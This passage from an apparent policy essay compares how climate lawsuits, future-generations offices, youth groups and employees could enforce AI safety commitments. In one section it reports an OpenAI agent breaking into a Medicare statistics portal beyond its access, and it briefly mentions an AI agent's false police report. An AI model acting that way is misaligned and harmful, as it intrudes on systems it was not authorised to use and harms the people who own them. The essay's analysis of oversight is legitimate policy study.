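The Dutch Supreme Court had gone further in the 2019 Urgenda case. It read the same Convention together with international climate agreements and scientific reports, and ordered the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The country narrowly met the target, helped by a mild winter and the Covid-19 pandemic. The order set a specific target with a deadline close enough that the politicians responsible could not leave the problem to their successors.

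In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked it what states must do to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what the legal consequences are if they don't. The court said that states have binding duties under treaties and general international law, and that a state that breaches them may have to stop the conduct and pay reparations. It also held that countries cannot choose whatever target they like under the Paris Agreement.

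The court was more cautious about future generations. It accepted that states should consider later generations' interests when carrying out their climate duties, but it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing duties, not as a separate duty. The opinion also gives nobody the right to sue on behalf of people not yet born.

An advisory opinion isn't binding, but national courts can rely on it. Rechtsanwälte Günther, a law firm acting for one side in the German proceedings, already cites this one to argue that the legal limit on warming is now 1.5 degrees. The German court used 1.75 degrees in 2021. A lower limit means a smaller carbon budget, and the firm says the world has nearly used up its budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 degrees. The German judges have not yet adopted the firm's reading of the opinion.

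The UN General Assembly has also given the opinion political support, passing a resolution in favour of it on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to the Swiss newsletter swissvox (*UNO-Generalversammlung erklärt Klimaschutz zur Rechtspflicht*). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against, so some of the countries whose emissions matter most rejected even a non-binding resolution.

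### What comparisons can show

To judge whether climate lawsuits change policy, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without them. Shearer compares Montana and Hawaii, two American states whose constitutions contain similar environmental rights. This controls for the legal basis of the claims, but not for much else. The states differ in at least three other ways. Montana produces coal, is run by Republicans, and had its case end in a judgment, while Hawaii imports most of its fuel, is run by Democrats, and had its case end in a settlement. With only two cases, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

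Adding the German and Swiss cases does not solve the problem, but it does show how much the answer depends on what we count.

| | Law or policy | Emissions | International commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Ban removed, other rules weakened | Probably no effect | None at stake |
| Navahine | Enforceable plan to 2045 | Too early to tell | None at stake |
| Neubauer | Stricter targets, looser enforcement since 2024 | Falling, but for several reasons | Could help the EU meet its joint target |
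| KlimaSeniorinnen | Little change because of the ruling | No visible effect | Judgment not fully carried out |

Three of the four cases count as successes if the test is whether the law changed soon after the ruling, but none do if the lawsuit must clearly have caused emissions to fall. Plaintiffs also won or settled all four, while most of the American cases in the previous section never got that far, so a study of victories alone would make litigation look more effective than it is.

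Columbia Law School's *Defining Success in Climate Litigation* (2025), a blog post that uses KlimaSeniorinnen as its example, argues that verdicts are too narrow a test of success, and that changes in public debate, pressure on politicians and momentum for activists should count too. These effects may well be real, and even a losing lawsuit can have them. But they are hard to measure, and a researcher could find them almost anywhere. The dispute over the Strasbourg judgment certainly got Swiss people talking about climate change, but much of the discussion was about foreign judges.

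A better study would compare places where plaintiffs sued with similar places where nobody did, over several years before and after the lawsuits. This would be hard. Germany's closest neighbours, for example, are useful comparisons because they were subject to the same European target and the same gas crisis, but their politicians could also read the Neubauer ruling and may have tightened their own laws to avoid a similar case.

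### Lawsuits and the four tasks

Litigants are fairly good at detecting a breach without waiting for the harm when there is something definite to check, such as a missed deadline in Hawaii or a gap in Germany's timetable. But they have no staff inside the government, and someone has to keep monitoring it after the case ends. The Swiss association has done this through its submissions, and Our Children's Trust has done it in Montana. Both are private organisations that could run out of money or move on to other cases.

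Lawsuits are most effective at making a breach public. Montana's government had to answer the plaintiffs' evidence in open court. Switzerland has repeatedly had to defend its climate policy before other European governments, and was still doing so in late 2026.

Courts can strike down a law or order a government to write a new one, which the Welsh Commissioner can't do. In these four cases, though, the people responsible hardly ever bore the consequences. Switzerland paid €80,000, which is trivial for a national government. Montana's legislators lost one provision and passed several others that they preferred, and their governor celebrated with them. German politicians did accept stricter targets, but most of the difficult emissions cuts were still years away.

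Ministers can't abolish a litigant as they might a public office, so the lasting risk is that legislators will undo what the plaintiffs have won. They can rewrite the statute, as they did in Montana and Germany, or try to weaken the courts, as some Montana legislators did in 2025. The Held plaintiffs now have to win again, and Montana's legislature could change the law once more when it meets in January 2027, before a judge has ruled on the 2025 version.

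## Who speaks today for people whom AI may harm later?

Climate plaintiffs did best where a legislature had already adopted numerical targets with deadlines. Commitments on AI are newer and vaguer, and the detailed ones come mostly from companies. A government that promised other countries to keep AI safe would therefore also have to make companies keep their promises.

### The promises so far

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models). The UK government listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, requires each company's framework to set thresholds, the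 levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

That promise is demanding and bears directly on long-horizon AI risk. But each company writes its own thresholds, much as Welsh public bodies write their own objectives. A company can withhold some commercially sensitive details from the public, and it can change its approach later as long as it publishes its reasons. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not name anyone to check or set any penalty for a company that breaks the promise.

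The deadline for publishing a framework was the easiest part to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, kept a list of the companies that had signed but not published. Four more companies had signed by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counted twelve companies with published policies. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one, ten months after the deadline. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Nvidia among the companies that had not published. Nvidia has since published a policy, and the list may have helped, though the company could have had other reasons. The commitments provide no penalty for the companies that still haven't published.

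The UK's AI Safety Institute was better placed to monitor an earlier promise. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to. The institute would have known this without investigating, just as an exporter knows when it can't sell its goods.

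Companies promised less in the next round of pledges. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, they made what Fortune (2026) describes as two core commitments, both voluntary. They agreed to study how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs, and to test models in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). Neither commitment addresses severe harm. Governments made their own declaration at the summit. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, but its principles are voluntary, and a monitor would struggle to prove that anyone had broken them.

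The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise within one country. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four requirements:

1. controls to monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
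2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These provisions would make breaches easier to find than the Seoul text does, although each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also lacks the one strong feature of the Seoul commitments, a point at which a company has to stop.

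The accord gained some dates in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, though not necessarily what the auditor found.

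The US government may also add pressure. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says that companies are responsible when their products hack websites, and that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission could help enforce voluntary promises, because a company that advertises a safety policy and ignores it may be deceiving its customers. But the commission protects consumers, and the people a distant disaster would hurt are not these companies' customers.

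### When somebody has been hurt

Some AI harms have the concentrated victims that Dai's theory requires. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old. The parents had records of their sons' conversations with the chatbots, so they knew whom to blame, and they didn't need an NGO to explain why it mattered. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, and agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Lawmakers were also pressing the companies, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for these changes.

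In another case, the victim was the Australian government, which did not notice the breach. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a senator had asked the government to release.

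OpenAI's security staff recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

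OpenAI said the agent had not reached any patient records. But at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the company agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence with an apology. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to attend.

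Dai's scheme would put the Medicare breach in the same category as secret nuclear programmes, because in both cases a state will defend itself but can't see the violation. Dai would expect states to pay for inspectors in such cases, but Australia relied on the company that had done the damage. A change that raises the risk of a disaster decades from now is harder to address, because no present victim would come forward even if somebody disclosed it.

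| | Who is hurt | Can they tell? | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a teenager | The teenager and the family | Yes, from the conversations | The family, in court |
| An agent breaks into a government portal | The government | Only after the company tells it | The government |
| A company weakens a safeguard against a distant disaster | Nobody yet | No | Volunteers, if anyone |

Australia's politicians moved quickly once they knew about the Medicare breach. On 10 November, about seven weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's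 *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. Legislation is not due until 2027, and OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

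Albanese described the hack as minor, but it still led to plans for a new regulator because it had an identifiable victim that Australians care about. The public was also receptive. In an August survey cited by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity.

Future people could benefit from the reporting that Australia is considering, which would cover hacking and "misaligned behaviour", roughly an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. If severe accidents usually follow smaller ones of the same type, rules written to protect Medicare will also provide early warning of worse accidents. The rules would help much less with dangers that aren't preceded by smaller accidents, or that build up through many lawful decisions.

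### Nobody was injured when Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had said since 2023 that it would pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It rewrote this policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

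It is unclear whether this broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and a policy of continuing because a rival is close behind seems to conflict with that. But the commitments also let companies revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic published the new policy. No court or inspector is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken the commitments.

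The change did attract criticism. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headed its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics like this can make a change of policy public, which is the second of the four tasks. The third task, imposing a cost, needed somebody with leverage, and the people who had it mostly lacked a reason to use it:

- **Customers** lost nothing they had paid for. Claude worked as well the day after the change as the day before.
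- **Investors** would have lost money in a pause, so the new policy was good for them.
- **The British and South Korean governments** had announced the Seoul commitments but gained no powers under them.
- **Rival companies** would have gained from a pause at Anthropic, much as exporters gain from an open market. But a rival that complained would have invited questions about when it planned to pause.
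- **Anthropic's employees** could have threatened to leave. Many of them also own shares in the company.

Unlike the families in the chatbot cases, nobody could show a judge what they had lost because of this change, even if it eventually contributes to a catastrophe.

There is a reasonable argument for what Anthropic did. If one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and a weaker company trying to make them safe. This is the temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is a problem for anyone trying to enforce one company's promise alone. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all act on it, none will pause. Someone acting for future people would probably achieve more by getting all the leading developers to accept one rule than by holding Anthropic to a promise its rivals hadn't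 made.

### Students and staff

Young people have already organised around AI. The best-known group is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager in California in 2020. It began with a campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions and later took up catastrophic risk. Encode co-sponsored a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It then co-sponsored a narrower bill, Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't.

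This is a considerable achievement for a small non-profit, though other groups also sponsored the bill. The law turned part of what companies had voluntarily promised in Seoul into a legal duty, much as Germany's parliament had done with the Paris temperature goal. It also made a paid official with a staff of lawyers responsible for penalizing companies that break it.

Encode has also faced the displeasure of a powerful company. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI that asked for, among other things, his private messages about the California bill. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk at the time, and Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. Kwon, who would later apologise in Sydney, said the company wanted to understand why Encode had got involved and who was funding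 it. That may have been the reason, but a subpoena costs OpenAI almost nothing and can take up weeks of a small group's time. Encode carried on, but a group with fewer lawyers might not have.

Youth groups have a good claim to speak for people who will be alive in 2080, because many of their members expect to be, but less claim to speak for people born after that. They also depend on companies or governments for information about what happens inside AI laboratories, so they are better at getting laws passed than at finding out who has broken them.

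Engineers at an AI company may know that it has skipped a test before any regulator does. Employees are also expensive to replace, which can give them more influence over the company than any commissioner for future generations has had. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were trying to restore their chief executive, not enforce a safety commitment, and they had a financial interest in keeping the company together because a planned sale of their shares depended on it.

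Some employees of AI companies have used their position to ask for more caution. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about dangers. They asked companies to set up a way to report concerns anonymously and to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the speed of AI development.

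People who sign such a statement may annoy their managers, so their signatures are better evidence of concern than an anonymous survey. Signing is still a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a company can usually ignore signatories who keep coming to work. Employees who do leave lose access to information about the next model. Senate Bill 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers, which makes the fourth task, surviving the displeasure of those responsible, a little easier for them. But none of these people has a duty to speak for those whom AI may harm later, and they can stop whenever a promotion or a new job makes it inconvenient.

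### What the official spokespeople have said about AI

Public offices for future generations do have such a duty, but the Welsh one has concentrated on other subjects. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) opens with the office's main conclusions and eleven calls to action. They cover food, culture, the living wage and preventing ill health, among other things, and none of them mentions AI. The Commissioner's briefing on the Act for the government elected in 2026 mentions AI only in a phrase that lists it beside food as a focus of work on the economy, and does not discuss severe harm from AI.

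Commissioner Derek Walker's most visible intervention on AI was his call for a pause on new data centres. A data centre uses local land and electricity, so the Commissioner can question public bodies and consult residents about it. But a model that a company trains in California has no such connection to a Welsh council.

This is a sensible use of a small budget. None of the public bodies under the Act develops frontier AI or signed the Seoul commitments. Walker could still publish advice about severe AI risk, but that would take time from subjects on which a Welsh health board or council might follow his advice.

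International bodies tend to deal with future generations and AI separately. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations and, at the same meeting, a Global Digital Compact that covers the governance of AI. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General had proposed a special envoy for future generations, who would advocate and advise but have no power to investigate governments or companies. Since December 2024 the European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. A different commissioner is responsible for its AI law.

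The Welsh office works with the UN and the EU commissioner, so it can pass ideas between them. But an official who understands long-term duties may know little about AI, and an AI regulator may have nobody asking how its decisions will affect people in 2080. Israel's commission covered technology, but it closed well before AI's long-term risks became an issue.

### Are the victims really future people?

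These offices' lack of interest may matter less if the danger is close. Some researchers warn that AI could cause severe harm within a few years, while others think such harm is decades away or may never happen. If a disaster came in 2036, everyone it hurt except children under ten would already be alive today. Most of them could vote on the matter before it happened, so it would be odd to appoint a commissioner for the unborn to speak for them. They would need reliable information and politicians who listened.

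But being alive would not be enough to make them organise. Suppose a company drops a safeguard, which adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone in a country of 60 million people. That is 6,000 deaths on average. If each resident would pay £200 to avoid the extra risk, their combined loss is £12 billion. A £1 million campaign with an even chance of restoring the safeguard would be worth £6 billion to them together but only £100 to each, so nobody would pay for it alone. If the safeguard costs the company £50 million, the company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Although these residents could all die, they face the same problem that the six million residents had with the polluting chemical firms.

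The figure of one in 10,000 is also invented, and in a real dispute nobody would know the added risk. One expert might put it at one in 100 and another at zero. A resident worried about AI could reasonably wait for them to agree, and the company could prolong the wait by commissioning a third expert.

People who expect an early disaster therefore have good reason to prefer ordinary remedies for diffuse harm. For example, governments employ inspectors to check aircraft engines because passengers can't, and those inspectors aren't seen as representatives of future generations. The Medicare case supports this view, since a government acted for living citizens once it knew what had happened. Future-generations offices could even be a distraction if they encourage voters to think of AI disasters as somebody else's problem.

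The argument changes if the harm is distant. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 90 in 2086, and many of the people with the most to lose from a disaster that year are not born yet. Informing the public cannot give them a vote in the 2020s. Parents and grandparents may care on their behalf, but politicians have found it easy to satisfy that concern with speeches alone. The reasons for giving future generations a proxy are much the same as for climate change.

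However, someone representing people in 2086 would know far less about AI than Germany's judges knew about carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet in much the same way in sixty years, so a court can add up emissions today. Nobody sixty years ago could have written a useful safety threshold for a modern AI model, and the companies that made the Seoul commitments already expect their approaches to change. Victims further in the future have a greater need for someone to speak for them, but that person will find it harder to tell which of today's promises will protect them.

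Some harms would fall on both living people and later generations. A disaster in 2036 that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from being born. Some philosophers think this would be the worst part, while others doubt that people who never exist can be victims. An enforcer can act without settling this question, because the same safeguard protects living people and gives later ones the chance to exist.

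## What would a proxy need in order to police AI commitments?

Governments' existing promises about AI are too vague to show what an enforcer could do with a clear one, so this section uses a made-up example. At a summit, a government promises other countries that no developer on its territory will train a model past a danger threshold without an outside safety review. The threshold is 50 points on an agreed test of how much AI research a model can do without human help. The governments chose this test because they fear that models above the threshold could build successors nobody can control, perhaps decades later.

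Two years later, a developer tests a half-trained model and it scores 54. A review would take four months. The developer tells the ministry that a foreign rival is close behind, and the minister replies in a private letter that the government does not object to the training continuing. The developer finishes training five months later without a review. Nobody has been hurt, the government hasn't broken any domestic law, and perhaps fifty people know about the letter.

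### An office with Welsh powers

An office with the Welsh Commissioner's powers would probably never learn of the letter. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Commissioner can demand information only during a section 20 review, and only from public bodies, which would include the ministry but not the developer. The review must also concern how the body sets and meets its own well-being objectives. To find the letter, the office would therefore have to use one of its rare reviews on AI without knowing that anything was wrong.

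Suppose an official tips off the office, which then opens a review and asks for the letter and the test score. The ministry could refuse, claiming that the law forbids it to pass on a score the developer shared in confidence. The claim might fail, but arguing about it would take weeks.

If the office did get the letter, it could publish or at least describe it in the report that must follow every review. The other governments at the summit would then know that one of them had broken its word. This is the most such an office could achieve, and the embarrassment might be enough to stop the minister from doing the same thing again.

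However, the report would come too late for this model. Walker's energy review spent its first months collecting views on what to investigate, and the training run in the example lasts only five months. The minister could also answer that a pause would have let a foreign company take the lead, and this would probably count as a "good reason" under section 22. The same government would then set the office's budget for the following year.

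### An office with Hungary's old powers

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could act only on environmental matters. He could have investigated how a data centre used cooling water, for example, but not the AI model it ran. If parliament gave an office the same powers over AI safety, those powers would be considerable, as the Hungarian Parliament's *Act LIX of 1993 on the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights (Ombudsman)* (1993) shows in the version that applied before 2012.

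An engineer at the developer could write to the ombudsman and ask him to keep her name secret, and the Act forbade anyone to disadvantage her for doing so. The ombudsman could request information from anyone, including a private company, and nobody could refuse on the grounds of business or state secrecy. If the developer refused, the ombudsman could go to a Budapest court, which had to decide within eight days, and nobody could appeal its order. He could then call on the developer to stop the activity and demand an answer within five days. If the answer didn't satisfy him, he could ask a court to forbid the activity. In principle, the case could be before a judge within about three weeks of the engineer's letter, while the model was still in training.

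Publication would be easier too. The ombudsman could tell the public that he had opened a case and what he had recommended, even if this revealed a business secret. Tóth Ambrusné writes that announcing an investigation was sometimes enough to make people take the environment into account. He could read state secrets but not reveal them, so a minister could prevent publication of the letter by classifying it in time.

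The case would probably fail in court. The Act let the ombudsman act against people who were damaging the environment illegally, but the developer in the example has broken no law. The promise was a statement made at a summit that bound only the government, and the minister has said in writing that the training can continue.

But if parliament had turned the promise into a law requiring a review above 50 points, the minister's letter would be an unlawful decision. The ombudsman could ask the authority above the decision-maker to overturn it, go to court if that failed, and request a suspension in the meantime, as long as he acted within 30 days of learning of the decision and 180 days of its date. That would leave enough time to interrupt a five-month training run.

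He would also need to win an argument about the score. The developer might say that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data and raised its score from 45 to 54. The Hungarian office's lawyers and scientists were suited to disputes about forests and factory noise, but probably none of them could have rerun a test on an AI model.

### Young people go to court

Young plaintiffs in the United States would have no power to look for the letter, because a court can usually order a defendant to hand over documents only once a case is under way. Even if somebody leaked the letter to a newspaper and they sued the government in federal court, they would have to show injury, causation and redressability, and the injury is a disaster that may never happen.

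Federal judges sometimes accept a risk as an injury. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court described the risk of catastrophic harm from climate change as remote but real, and thought it enough that regulating cars would reduce the risk somewhat. But Massachusetts had already lost some of its coast to the sea, and Congress had given it the right to challenge the agency.

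The court became stricter in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. They couldn't show that it had done so, and five of the nine justices ruled that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The majority conceded in a footnote that the court had sometimes asked only for a "substantial risk", and lower courts have used both phrases since.

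In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false warnings had stayed in the agency's files and the risk that someone would see them had not materialized. But the court added that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough. The teenagers should therefore ask for an order rather than damages.

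The best-known ruling on how large a risk must be before a group can sue over it is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The council, an environmental group, challenged a rule that let American companies keep making methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The judges first dismissed the case, after calculating that the group's members could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death. They reversed themselves when experts explained that the risk should be measured over a lifetime. The industry estimated that the rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing non-fatal skin cancer, and the government estimated 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four cases among them, and the judges decided that this was enough for it to sue.

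Comparing the risk from the skipped review with the industry's figure is less helpful than it looks, even if an expert testified that the review's omission had added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal disaster within the teenagers' lifetimes. Each teenager would then face a risk twenty times as large, and of something much worse than a treatable cancer.

Adding plaintiffs to a group raises the chance that at least one of them will be harmed if the risk strikes people separately, but not if everyone shares the same risk. Skin cancer strikes people more or less separately, so if 500,000 people each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 92 per cent. But if an AI disaster that would kill everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the chance that a group of 500,000 contains a victim is also 1 in 10,000, the same as for a single plaintiff.

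The pesticide figures also came from a model that both sides accepted, while an estimate for AI would rest on experts' guesses. Winters (2013) criticises courts for insisting on such numbers, because quantifying a risk can hide policy choices inside a calculation and leave room for self-interested manoeuvring. For example, an AI developer could easily find an expert who put the risk at one in a billion.

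Since 2006, courts have also become less receptive to claims based on increased risk. Sturkie and Logan (2011) follow four later such claims in the same appeals court and describe how Judge David Sentelle repeatedly criticised them. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled in Summers v. Earth Island Institute that a group has to identify a member who will be affected, and can't rely on the odds that one will be.

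The end of the pesticide case is even more discouraging for enforcing international promises. The United States had agreed with other countries to phase out methyl bromide by 2005, apart from critical uses. The countries then settled how much the United States could produce for those uses, on the understanding that it would use its existing stocks first. NRDC argued that the government had allowed the maximum new production without subtracting the stocks, and had refused to disclose how large they were. As in the invented example, NRDC was accusing a government of ignoring a limit it had accepted abroad.

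The D.C. Circuit held that these agreements were "not enforceable in federal court". It reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious doubts about whether Congress can let an international body write American law. The agreements were made under a treaty that the Senate had ratified and Congress had built into the Clean Air Act. A promise made at an AI summit would have no such treaty or statute behind it, so the teenagers could lose even if they proved their injury.

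### The first lawsuits about catastrophic AI risk

A judge has already applied the three conditions to AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer representing himself, sued OpenAI in 2025 to keep its products out of the state until it adopted better safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explains that he mainly wanted the company to keep its promises, such as spending 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research. The case is a useful test because he was trying to enforce a company's promise as a private citizen.

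In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against the plaintiff on all three conditions. On injury, the judge italicised every "could", "may" and "potential" in his complaint and found his fears for jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language too speculative. He also hadn't shown that the harms he feared would affect him differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake. On causation and redressability, the judge pointed out that other companies with similar systems could keep operating in Hawaii if OpenAI left.

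Hunt had cited Massachusetts v. EPA in reply, but the judge distinguished it because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right that Hunt lacked. Hunt had also told the court that the Navahine climate settlement supplied "the exact legal framework", according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). The settlement did not help him because Hawaii's public trust protects natural resources and binds the state rather than OpenAI. The judge let him rewrite his other claims, and by October 2025 he had filed a new complaint and asked for another order, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

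The teenagers in the invented example have a better case than Hunt in some ways, because they are challenging one letter about one model, and a judge could order the government to insist on the review without supervising anyone for decades. But the causal chain from the letter to their deaths runs through years of decisions by engineers, companies and other governments. The appeals judges in Lighthiser thought a much shorter chain, from a presidential order to a coal permit, was speculative. The foreign rival would also keep training its own model whatever an American court ordered.

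On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company in a California state court. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an order forbidding each company to develop or deploy anything more capable than its best current model. One of the law firms on the case is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that could come to play the role for AI that Our Children's Trust has played for the climate.

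The case avoids several of Hunt's difficulties. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, and suing five leading developers at once makes it harder for each to blame the others. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists events that have already happened (the July attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police) before it turns to the companies' own warnings about human extinction. In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, calls developing such systems a public nuisance.

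Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. Advocacy groups may be able to meet this test, because the state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a doctors' association could count as a loss the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. As a public proxy, the attorney general doesn't have to show any loss, so standing would hardly come up if he brought the same case.

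The remedy is the weak point. An order to freeze five companies' best models is easy to write, but a judge would have to decide, perhaps for years, whether each new model is "more capable" than the last. The parties would dispute, for example, whether a model that is better at chemistry but worse at French counts as more capable. The plaintiffs are also asking one county's court to settle a question that Congress and the president have left open, so they are likely to face some form of the objection that defeated the Juliana plaintiffs.

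### Would a constitutional right help?

Some states and countries have constitutions that mention future generations, which would give plaintiffs there a right to rely on, but that right often wouldn't cover AI. Montana's covers the environment, and teenage plaintiffs there would struggle to show how an AI system harms it. Hungary's Article P has a similar limit. According to *Decision No. 14/2020. (VII. 6.) AB of the Constitutional Court of Hungary* (Pánovics, 2021), the court's forest ruling gives the state the duties of a trustee, but AI safety isn't among the things it holds in trust.

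Germany has a general right to life, which fits AI better, but the young people in Neubauer won because the court had a carbon budget to work with, not because the state had failed to protect their lives. Judges can't calculate a budget for AI disasters, but they could compare 54 with 50 if parliament had put the threshold into a statute.

The plaintiffs would have their best chance in a country that has both a broad right to protection and a law that specifies the threshold. In the United States, Congress could achieve much of this without amending the Constitution, by writing the threshold into law and giving citizens a right to demand the review. That would put the teenagers in a position closer to Massachusetts's, although a danger that everyone shares equally might still not give them the personal interest they need to sue.

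### What the office would need

In all three versions of the example, the promise has to be in domestic law, or the office has little to enforce. The other requirements follow from where each attempt failed.

| What the office needs | What happens in the example without it | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential test results | The office never learns about the score of 54 | Hungary's old ombudsman, who could demand papers from anyone |
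| Technical staff | The developer blames a faulty test and nobody can check | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| A right to go to court | The minister gives a reason and the training continues | Hungary's old ombudsman |
| Money that ministers don't control | The minister who wrote the letter sets the next budget | The Auditor General for Wales |
| Protection against abolition | The government closes the office after its first victory | None that has proved fully reliable |

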